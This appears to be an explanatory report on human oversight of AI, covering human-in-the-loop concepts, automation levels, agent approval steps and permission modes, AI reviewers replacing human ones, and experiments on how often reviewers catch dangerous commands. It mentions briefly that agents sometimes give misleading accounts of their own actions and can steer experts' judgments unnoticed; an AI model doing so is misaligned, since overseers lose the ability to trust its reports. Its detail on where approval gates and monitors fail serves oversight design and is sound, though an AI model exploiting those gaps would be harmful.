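# How people keep control of AI decisions, and when they hand it over

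## What keeping a human in the loop means

Human oversight of AI is everything people do to monitor, approve, correct, override or stop an automated system. Its best-known form is the human in the loop, where the system cannot act until a person decides or approves. Lawmakers often require it when a machine's decisions could hurt someone. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites Ben Green's list of over forty policies that prescribe human oversight of algorithms in government decisions. But the phrase is loose enough to cover both a person who weighs every case and one who clicks the same button several hundred times a day. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises developers and agencies for offering a "human in the loop" as reassurance without explaining what the human does.

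### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose an online shop uses a system to pay refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for 40 euros back. The system reads the message, looks up the order and finds that the claim qualifies. If the system pays only after a clerk presses "approve", the clerk is in the loop. If the system pays at once while a supervisor watches the payments on a screen and can block one or freeze them all, the supervisor is on the loop. If nobody approves or watches the individual payments, humans are out of the loop, even if an accountant looks at the monthly total.

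In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop by their causal role. When a person is in the loop, the process can't produce a decision without their contribution. When a person is on the loop, the process runs by default, and they can redirect it. For example, if everyone in a refund department were out sick, no refunds would go out if the staff were in the loop, but if they were on the loop, the system would still pay every claim it accepted, including fraudulent ones.

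If a decision needs a clerk's signature, it can't go ahead without the clerk, even one who signs without thinking. For that reason, Baum and Laux don't call such a clerk an overseer. They reserve oversight for someone who is prepared to notice trouble and able to step in, and they treat it as an on-the-loop role. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses the term the same way. This is narrower than the ordinary meaning, which would surely include a clerk who reads each claim and turns down the bad ones. But the definition rests on a sound warning that you can tell little about how well a person checks from their position in the process.

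By contrast, Crootof and her co-authors count anyone who can affect an individual decision as in the loop, even if they are ineffective, because laws regularly put people there without making sure they can do the job. They also point out that whether a human is in the loop depends on which task the loop covers. An elevator without an operator has no human in the loop if the task is only moving the car, but the passenger is in the loop if the task includes choosing the floor. The refund system is ambiguous in the same way, because a manager wrote the rule about broken lamps.

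The practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that having a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to having a human on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to build confidence in a system before seeing how to "incrementally release the human".

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers drew finer distinctions than these decades ago. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how an operator's control of remotely operated underwater vehicles should vary with the degree of automation, and introduced a ten-level scale that people still use. The table paraphrases the version most later writers quote, which comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The refund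 examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the computer does | In the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A clerk reads the complaint, decides and sends the money |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A list shows refund, part refund, replacement, credit and refusal |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The list shows only refund and replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a refund, and the clerk makes the payment |
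| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The money goes out when the clerk presses "approve" |
| 6 | Leaves the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The money goes out after ten minutes unless the clerk cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The clerk gets a notice of every payment |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The clerk can look payments up |
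| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when the program selects the case | The clerk sees only the payments that the software flags |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | No clerk hears of the payment or can stop it |

Baum and Laux object that the scale's even steps hide a break between levels 5 and 6. If a clerk does nothing, the payment is stopped at level 5 but goes through at level 6, even though the two screens might look nearly identical to the customer, with one button and one waiting period. From level 7 upward, the scale mostly describes how much a person learns after the payment, which is useful only if the shop can still get the money back.

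The 2000 paper's point is that a single ladder also can't usefully describe a system that automates some stages of a task more than others. Parasuraman and his co-authors split the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. The shop's software might collect the order history and the courier's record with no human help, calculate a probability of fraud, leave the decision entirely to a clerk, and then make the payment automatically. The paper adds that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, so a designer has to ask what job remains for the person at each stage.

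The early stages matter more than they seem to, because a clerk who makes the final decision but sees only a fraud score and a two-line summary is relying on information the software selected. People also tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgment beside the machine from people who form it through the machine. A judge can compare a defendant's risk score with her own reading of the case. A surgeon whose view includes computer-drawn tissue boundaries is also in the loop, but has no independent view to compare with the machine's, because he could not reach the same judgment with the display turned off.

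### Three roots of the idea

The person in the loop has had quite different jobs in different fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's use of the term to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

The aviation line of research, which includes the undersea work, starts from an operator supervising a machine that runs by itself for short periods under limited conditions. The operator gives it instructions, watches it, and takes over when something goes wrong. In this tradition's classic complaint about the arrangement, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers think of the operator as unreliable and try to get rid of him, yet leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tend to be the hard tasks, and he is out of practice when he has to do them.

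In the weapons debate, the human is an officer who authorises force, and the main worry is who chose to kill. A 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty sorted weapons by whether a human must start the attack, can abort it, or has no part in it. These categories match the distinction between in, on and out of the loop almost exactly. Here too, much of the argument depends on where the loop begins and ends. Crootof and her co-authors note that the International Committee of the Red Cross limited its concern to selecting and attacking targets. That leaves out the people who build and operate software that recommends targets, although a recommendation can be just as deadly.

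In machine learning, the phrase took on a more modest meaning, in which the human labels data. In one common method, active learning, the program repeatedly selects the examples whose labels it predicts with the least confidence, and an annotator labels them. At the shop, a clerk would mark old claims as honest or fraudulent so that the software could learn the difference. Her labels would affect only future decisions, so she would not be stopping any payment herself.

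Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the ordinary user of an AI product now does all of these jobs at once. When software asks a user for permission to proceed, the user is supposed to catch mistakes like a pilot and authorise the act like an officer. The developer may also use the click as training data, and few users will have knowingly taken on all three roles.

### What people want from oversight

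People want different things from the human in the loop. Crootof and her co-authors list nine reasons for having one, including some that have little to do with good decisions, such as slowing a process down or preserving jobs. Most of the argument about AI concerns three aims: fewer errors, someone who answers for the result, and decisions made by the people entitled to make them.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to find benefit fraud. The software flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor. When no reply came, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, without any human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93 percent in these cases. In cases with a human reviewer, the rate was 44 percent. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap is not a clean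 measure of what reviewers add. The gap is still large, but an error rate of 44 percent means that adding a person did not solve the problem. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud determination.

The 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* shows that holding a person accountable for a system does not necessarily make it safe. The ship's touchscreen navigation system was prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer steering control by accident. The notice showing which station had control was too small for either helmsman to realise that the wrong one was steering. Ten sailors died. The Navy found the captain at fault and charged him with homicide, while nobody who developed or deployed the technology faced any known consequences. Researchers call a person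 in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) reports the same worry in medicine, where doctors and even patients could take the blame for a failure that began in an opaque system.

Whether people are entitled to a human decision-maker is a separate question. An essay in Jotwell, an online law journal, cites the US Supreme Court's rule in *Morgan v. United States* that whoever hears a case must also decide it. The essay argues that courts owe people a chance to plead before someone who can understand what a prison stay or the loss of benefits is like. An official who listens politely and then types the facts into a machine that decides the case breaks that rule, even if the machine makes fewer errors. Someone who cares only about accuracy will find this stubborn, but that disagreement is about values, so more test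 data won't settle it.

Suppose the refund department's software makes fewer mistakes than the clerks. Removing the clerks reduces errors, but then no particular person answers to a customer the software wrongly marks as a fraud. If the shop brings back one clerk to sign for everything, it has someone to blame, but the decisions don't improve. A careful junior clerk might catch every mistake but lack the authority to refund 20,000 euros, while the finance director has that authority but may use it badly.

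### What changes with AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. The refund system described so far gives the overseer one thing to check, a yes or no on a claim. An agent doing the same job might open the order database, read the courier's tracking page, ask the customer for a photograph, update the customer's bank details, send the money and write an apology. The overseer then has many actions to check, and the problem may be in their sequence rather than in any one of them. Updating bank details and paying a refund are both routine, but an update followed a minute later by a large payment to the new account could be theft.

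Mitchell and her colleagues describe how checking AI's work became harder in stages. With older predictive systems, a person checked a single output, such as a risk score. Generative AI made this harder because a long text or a piece of code often has no single correct answer to compare it with. Agents also take intermediate actions, faster than anyone can properly review them. The person meant to review those actions is usually also the person who wants the task finished.

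*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that human review of general-purpose AI is incoherent for many tasks. A narrow tool does one job with known accuracy, and an officer can judge its score alongside other evidence. A general-purpose system does the officer's analysis itself, and checking it properly takes the time the system was supposed to save. This argument seems right where checking means redoing the work, as with a summary of a thick case file. It is less convincing where checking is much faster than doing the work, as when a clerk confirms in seconds that a photograph shows a broken lamp. How much oversight of agents is practical depends a good deal on how many of their actions can be checked that quickly.

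People who oversee agents also need different information. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a person on the loop needs a signal that separates bad actions from unusual ones, and reviewers later need a record of actions instead of predictions. The agent's summary is a poor substitute for that record because agents sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did. Mitchell and her colleagues recommend checking such summaries against the raw logs.

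### Points of control

People can control an agent before its release, before an action, during the action and after it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) similarly extends human involvement from the first requirements through design and deployment to governance. Before release, the shop can test the agent on old complaints, deny it access to the payroll, cap refunds at 100 euros or let only a few employees use it. Before an action, it can add an approval step, where the agent must pause until someone permits the next move. During the action, a supervisor can watch the agent and stop it. Afterwards, staff can read the logs, recover money and change the rules.

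Which of these points works depends on whether a human has time to act and whether the action can be undone. Baum and Laux use the example of a self-driving car. The car can wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, and the driver can overrule its choice of route, but emergency braking is over before anyone could react. People can control the braking only in advance, by setting how sensitive it is. Review after the event mainly improves later decisions. The shop may recover a mistaken refund, but it cannot recall a customer list that the agent has emailed to a stranger.

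*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests combining forms of human oversight according to what is at stake. Having a person approve every decision gives the strongest control but is the slowest, and it turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many decisions. Reviewing only overall results, which the book calls being "over the loop", works at any volume, but reviewers notice harm to an individual late. In the shop, managers might approve the system and read its weekly totals while a supervisor monitors payments as they go out. A clerk would sign off only on refunds above 500 euros or refunds to customers whom a mistake would hurt most.

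## Approval steps in AI agents

Most of an agent's actions never reach an approval step. Software around the agent sorts each proposed action, letting routine ones run, refusing a few and sending the rest to a person to decide. How much control people keep therefore depends heavily on the sorting rule, which someone usually wrote before the task began.

### From proposal to record

An agent proposes an action by naming a tool, such as "issue refund", and filling in details, such as an order number and an amount. Before the action runs, the surrounding software checks the proposal against rules that the developer, the employer or the user has set. These rules can conflict, so the agent-building toolkit from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies them in a fixed order. It first checks for a rule that forbids the action, which holds even if the user has switched off the other checks.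 It then checks the general mode of the session, followed by any rule that allows the action. If none of these settles the matter, the software requests a decision.

The agent then waits while a request appears on someone's screen. A reviewer who sees only "Allow this action?" has little information on which to base a decision. *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends that a request include a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of what the agent has done so far. The history is probably the most useful, since an agent's account of its own reasons can mislead.

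When an AI agent asks for approval, the user's answer can also cover later actions. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, users may be able to decline, allow the action once, allow it along with future low-risk actions on the same account, or always allow supported actions. After either of the last two choices, ChatGPT may take the next action without asking. OpenAI doesn't offer "always allow" in employer-managed workspaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

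In case nobody answers an approval request, AWS recommends setting a time limit, after which the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. Snowflake, a cloud data company, advises customers in *Permission modes* to keep approvals on for overnight tasks. A task will stall if it reaches an approval prompt, but Snowflake considers that safer than a runaway agent.

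The last step is to record the decision. AWS recommends logging who made it, why and when. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can log each approval or denial and whether it came from a user or a setting, but customers have to turn on log export, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The source matters in an investigation because an entry that only said "approved" would not show whether a manager had reviewed a refund or a forgotten rule had let it through.

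### Refunding 40 dollars and refunding 4,000

AWS recommends sorting an agent's actions into three tiers by their impact and how easily someone can reverse them. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It also carries out medium-risk actions but notifies an operator, and it waits for approval before taking high-risk or irreversible ones. For example, a shop might let its agent read any order and issue refunds of up to $100 without asking. The agent would also issue refunds between $100 and $1,000 but notify a manager, and it would need approval for larger ones.

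A customer wants 40 dollars back for a broken lamp. The agent reads the order and the courier's record, then proposes the refund. The amount is under the limit, so the payment goes through, and the log records the rule that allowed it.

The same afternoon, a hotel requests a refund of 4,000 dollars for a hundred broken lamps. The agent again reads the order without needing approval, but it can't issue the refund until the manager approves it. The manager sees the order, the photographs, the account that would receive the money and the hotel's earlier refunds. She might approve, refuse, or ask the hotel to send the lamps back first. Her approval covers one payment of that amount to that account, so if the agent changes either, it has to ask again. The log records her name, her reason and the time.

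A shop that sets an approval limit for each refund also needs one for the daily total, because a hundred refunds of 40 dollars would cost it 4,000 dollars without triggering a request. A fraudulent change to a customer's bank details costs nothing in itself, which is a good reason to sort actions by impact and reversibility, as AWS does, and not by amount alone.

It also matters where the shop puts the limit. If it writes "ask before large refunds" in the agent's instructions, the limit holds only as long as the agent follows them. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, which blocks unapproved payments whatever the agent does. *Permission modes*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives similar advice. If a user types "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't upload its code, the automated check treats this as a boundary.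 For a hard guarantee, though, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

### Ways to ask less often

A prompt before each action shows the person exactly what the agent is about to do. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an agent, Work, that stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. This is bearable when the agent sends three emails, but a coding agent may run hundreds of commands in an afternoon. By default, Claude Code originally asked about every command and file change. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), this meant that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

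Users can instead approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it can't edit the source code until the user accepts. The user can then let the agent work under automated review, approve each edit by hand, or send it back to planning. Claude in Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, has a similar step in its older side panel. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, the plan lists the websites the agent will use and the approach it will take, and the agent must ask again before using any other site.

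A plan lets a person object to the overall approach, which is hard to do when reviewing commands one at a time. But the person approves the plan before anyone knows what the agent will find while carrying it out. Even with an approved plan, the browser agent asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information into a page.

A standing permission is an approval that also covers similar future actions. The more broadly the user words it, the more control they give up. A Claude Code rule that allows one named test command lets the agent rerun the tests. A rule that looks much the same in the settings file, but allows any command starting with "python", lets the agent run any program it can write in Python, which is permission for nearly everything.

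Products can also reserve approval steps for actions that cannot be undone. Anthropic's agent for office work, Cowork, needs explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file, according to *Get started with Claude Cowork*. Codex always requires approval before calling an outside tool labelled "destructive", so the protection depends on the toolmaker labelling the tool correctly. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases or permanently deleting anything, even if the user permits it.

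A sandbox makes many approvals unnecessary by restricting what the agent can reach. By default, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in the current project folder, while the operating system blocks network access and changes outside that folder. The agent asks for approval only when it needs to cross that boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval.

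The agent can still ruin the files inside its sandbox, so OpenAI recommends saving versions of the work often enough to roll back small mistakes. A sandbox also does little to protect accounts that the user has connected. Cowork runs its commands in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic points out that this protects the user's computer but doesn't change what the agent can do through the access the user has granted. If that access includes sending email, the agent can still send messages that embarrass the user.

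### How current products compare

The table shows the usual starting settings in late 2026. Users and employers can change most of them.

| Product | Runs without asking a person | Stops for a person | Who decides by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Reading, edits in the project folder, and other actions that the AI reviewer allows | Actions under the user's "ask" rules, and further actions after repeated blocks | An AI reviewer |
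| Claude Cowork | Actions that the AI reviewer allows, and most tools that the user has set to "always allow" | Permanent deletion, and tools that the user has set to "always ask" | An AI reviewer on most paid plans, as the change rolls out; a person on Enterprise plans |
| Codex | Reading, editing and running commands in the project folder | Internet access, edits elsewhere, and tools with a "destructive" label | The user |
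| Mistral Work | Steps that change nothing in an outside system | Creating, modifying, sending, posting or deleting | The user |

The products' names for these settings are confusing. Codex has a preset called "Auto", in which the agent works freely in the project folder and a person decides about anything beyond it. In Claude's "Auto" mode, an AI reviewer makes that decision. OpenAI's equivalent of Claude's mode is "Auto-review", which users have to choose. If an employer allowed "auto" in both products, its staff would still make these decisions in Codex but not in Claude.

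OpenAI uses the same three levels for its office agent. According to TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*, the agent by default asks the user before it goes outside its own workspace, Auto-review leaves that decision to an AI, and full access removes the barriers. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends starting with the asking mode for most tasks. Users have to enable the other two modes in the desktop app's settings before they can select them. Agents that companies build for their own staff need human approval by default for any action that writes data, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, though the person who builds the agent can change this.

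Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, has a supervised mode, in which the user reviews each action before it is applied, and an "autopilot" mode for work that the user trusts it to do alone. When a tool has only these two settings, the only alternative for a user who tires of the prompts is full autonomy. Much of the recent design work has gone into creating options between the two.

### What people do with approval steps

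Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about users. It covers millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the prompts off.

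Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and next stopping. More experienced users interrupted about 9 percent. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that, with experience, people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and intervene when it goes wrong.

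That reading is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people were guarding against harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the two most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent) and because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent). Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five most common reasons that Anthropic listed. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who found the agent unreliable may have quit before their 750th session, which would make experienced users look more trusting than newcomers even if nobody changed their habits.

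For agents that customers built themselves, Anthropic could examine only single actions, and it used Claude to classify almost a million of them. About 73 percent appeared to have a human involved in some way. This is an upper limit because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Humans were involved in 67 percent of actions in complex work, compared with 87 percent in the simplest tasks. Unnoticed mistakes can presumably do the most damage in complex tasks, but these tasks have so many steps that approving each one becomes impractical.

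Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer. If that estimate is roughly right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action and interrupt people for fewer than one action in a hundred. This rule would still miss harm from a sequence of reversible actions.

Anthropic concluded that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action, because such rules would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It would prefer that governments ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, which are more useful when they stop less often. Still, its figures from later in the year suggest that many users would have found a way around such a rule.

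Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allowed any such command outright and another 43 percent had broad rules, such as one for "python", which it considers essentially equivalent. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule, but even in the second case, about a quarter of all users had given the agent permission for nearly everything. The share of users with a standing permission was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

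Twenty-five percent of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission checks. Some of these may have run in isolated environments where little could go wrong, but in the others, the agent could run almost any command without approval.

### From human reviewer to AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is a separate automated check that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person. Anthropic released a preview of one, called auto mode, for Claude Code on 24 March 2026. OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in late April. Anthropic made auto mode available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, which cover individual subscribers and smaller organisations. Hall (2026) reported the change that day in *PSA*, on the technology site 9to5Mac.

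On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, on the same plans. By November, current versions of Claude Code started interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, both in a terminal and in the VS Code editor. Users who had chosen another default could keep it.

Companies gave two reasons for the move. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) writes for Anthropic that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Trębacz and her colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. At that rate, the 720 interruptions in their example would fall to three or four.

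The second reason is safety. Anthropic cites an experiment in which its reviewer blocked dangerous commands far more often than 1,053 paid testers did. Switching to auto mode removes a check for users who read every prompt carefully, but adds one for users who had skipped all checks. It also adds one for users with a very broad standing permission, because auto mode sets such rules aside while it runs. Gusto, a company quoted by Anthropic, adopted auto mode because the constant prompts were pushing engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

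In Claude Code, the AI reviewer's authority has limits. The user's own rules come first, and reading files or editing them in the project folder normally needs no review. Most other actions go to the reviewer. By default, it lets the agent install software the project already lists, for example, but blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and merging code that no human has approved. A user can clear some of these blocks by naming the exact action and what makes it risky, but that approval normally covers one action. The reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

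Codex's reviewer has a narrower job because the sandbox stays in place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The reviewer sees only requests that would otherwise go to a person. It can approve low- and medium-risk actions where policy allows. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and policy rules out critical-risk actions. Requests to operate other applications on the user's computer still go to the user.

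Claude Code and Codex both return the decision to a person when the automated reviewer keeps refusing actions. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and resumes automated review once the user approves an action. In Codex, an agent whose action is refused must find a safer approach or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in one turn. The user can then approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too, and can refuse it again if policy doesn't let users override that kind of block.

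Returning a decision to a person helps only if someone is there to make it. When Claude Code runs unattended and reaches the same number of blocks, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of the task. In Cowork, a scheduled task that needs a tool set to "always ask" may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. Whoever checks the work later needs to know which of these happened.

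Neither company recommends leaving everything to the reviewer. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it advised people to use it in isolated environments. It still tells developers to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on) themselves. For office work, it advises people to watch closely or return to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. OpenAI warns that Auto-review can make mistakes and should complement good sandbox design and monitoring. *Running Codex safely* describes a similar combination for OpenAI's own staff, who use Auto-review for routine requests but must keep Codex inside a sandbox, with approval required for unfamiliar internet domains.

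Some default settings are similarly cautious. If an organisation uses Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, Claude Code starts in manual mode unless someone chooses another mode.

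## How well human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes

People who review a machine's work often approve mistakes they could have recognised. How many they catch depends heavily on the setting. In three experiments from 2026, reviewers stopped 14, 39 and 60 percent of the bad actions or faulty results researchers had planted. They did worst when one dangerous request arrived among many harmless ones, which is also how someone supervising an AI agent is most likely to encounter one.

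### One dangerous command in a long session

The lowest figure comes from the experiment that Anthropic cited when it made AI review the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers for a paid coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

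Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 (89 percent) of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Adding a human check after the AI reviewer would have helped little, because testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, about 5 percent. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

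Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Testers who clicked without reading may also have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would put more careless people in the late group even if nobody grew tired. But about five in six testers approved a clearly dangerous command early on, before they had much time to tire, so fatigue can't explain most of the misses.

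In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share at 93 percent in March. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one command in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. But users reject 39 percent of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people read plans carefully but approve prompts with little thought. That is probably part of the explanation, but people also have more reasons to reject a plan. They may want a different feature, whereas few care which command the agent uses to search a folder.

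Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and someone whose own customer database was at risk would probably read more carefully than a paid tester in a practice environment. But people also tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The experiment covered only one kind of task, approving a coding agent's commands, so it would be a mistake to apply the 13.6 percent to a doctor checking a scan or a clerk checking a refund.

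Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the share of safe commands that the AI reviewer wrongly blocked. The 89 percent is hard to interpret without it, because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100 percent. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, saw a block in about 10 percent of its sessions. The reviewer evidently lets most work proceed, but that figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones.

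Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. These sessions had real stakes, which the experiment lacked. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

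Simon Willison (2026), an independent software developer, wrote on his weblog that he found the central claim believable and agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the AI reviewer still missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

### Reviewers who caught more

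Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people who didn't work in software. Thirty-four of them approved or refused every action that a simulated assistant proposed during an imaginary day of email and travel. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a 25-dollar lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants blocked 59.6 percent of these, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

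Several things made their job easier. The whole study took about eleven minutes, and each request described the action in plain language. Participants had also just answered questions about when an assistant should spend money or delete files, which probably put them on their guard. More than a third of the requests were overreach, so participants who had just refused one had a reason to read the next. A reviewer who has seen forty harmless commands has less reason to read closely, because they expect the next one to be harmless too and are nearly always right.

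Approving an action in Yan's study wasn't always a mistake. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, presumably because they thought it helpful. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the share of overreach that participants blocked rises to about 68 percent.

Mistakes are harder to catch when they look like finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39 percent), although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants readily noticed that something was wrong when the checks failed and displayed a comment about the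 problem.

The programmers who missed a defect usually didn't suspect it. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so an employer would learn little by asking reviewers how sure they felt. Time was a better clue, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on those where they missed it. When they fixed the defect, they also spent more of that time not typing, which fits with reading and thinking, though finding a defect also creates extra work.

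### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias and approval fatigue can both lead to careless approvals, but they have different causes. Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up, so rest should help. Automation bias can lead even a well-rested reviewer to accept a wrong suggestion on the first request of the morning. It can also keep someone from looking for a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

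In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, three researchers working with Anthropic (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) measured how far an agent can steer experts who have plenty of time. They asked 50 specialists in causal analysis to judge whether an advice programme for farms had worked. The specialists spent about an hour on the analysis with Claude Code, then recommended expanding or ending the programme. During the analysis, they faced four choices between two defensible methods. A coin flip decided which method the agent favoured, and the agent made an honest case for it.

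The specialists chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't an error. The effect on the final recommendation was also much weaker, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Still, the result for the four choices is too large to dismiss for that reason. A person who has absorbed an agent's preferences without noticing can't independently check them.

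People don't always defer to machines. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment with a diagnostic tool that outperformed two-thirds of the radiologists taking part. Seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance on average, and they often overruled it when its confidence was high. They needed to know when the tool was likely to be right. That is much harder to teach than a general distrust of machines, which would have made their performance worse.

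### Losing the skill to check

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves operators out of practice for the hardest tasks. She also found it ironic that designers automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then expect the operator to tell whether the machine is doing it well. She cited research in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when little happened. The most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

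The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. It compared 1,443 examinations that experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent.

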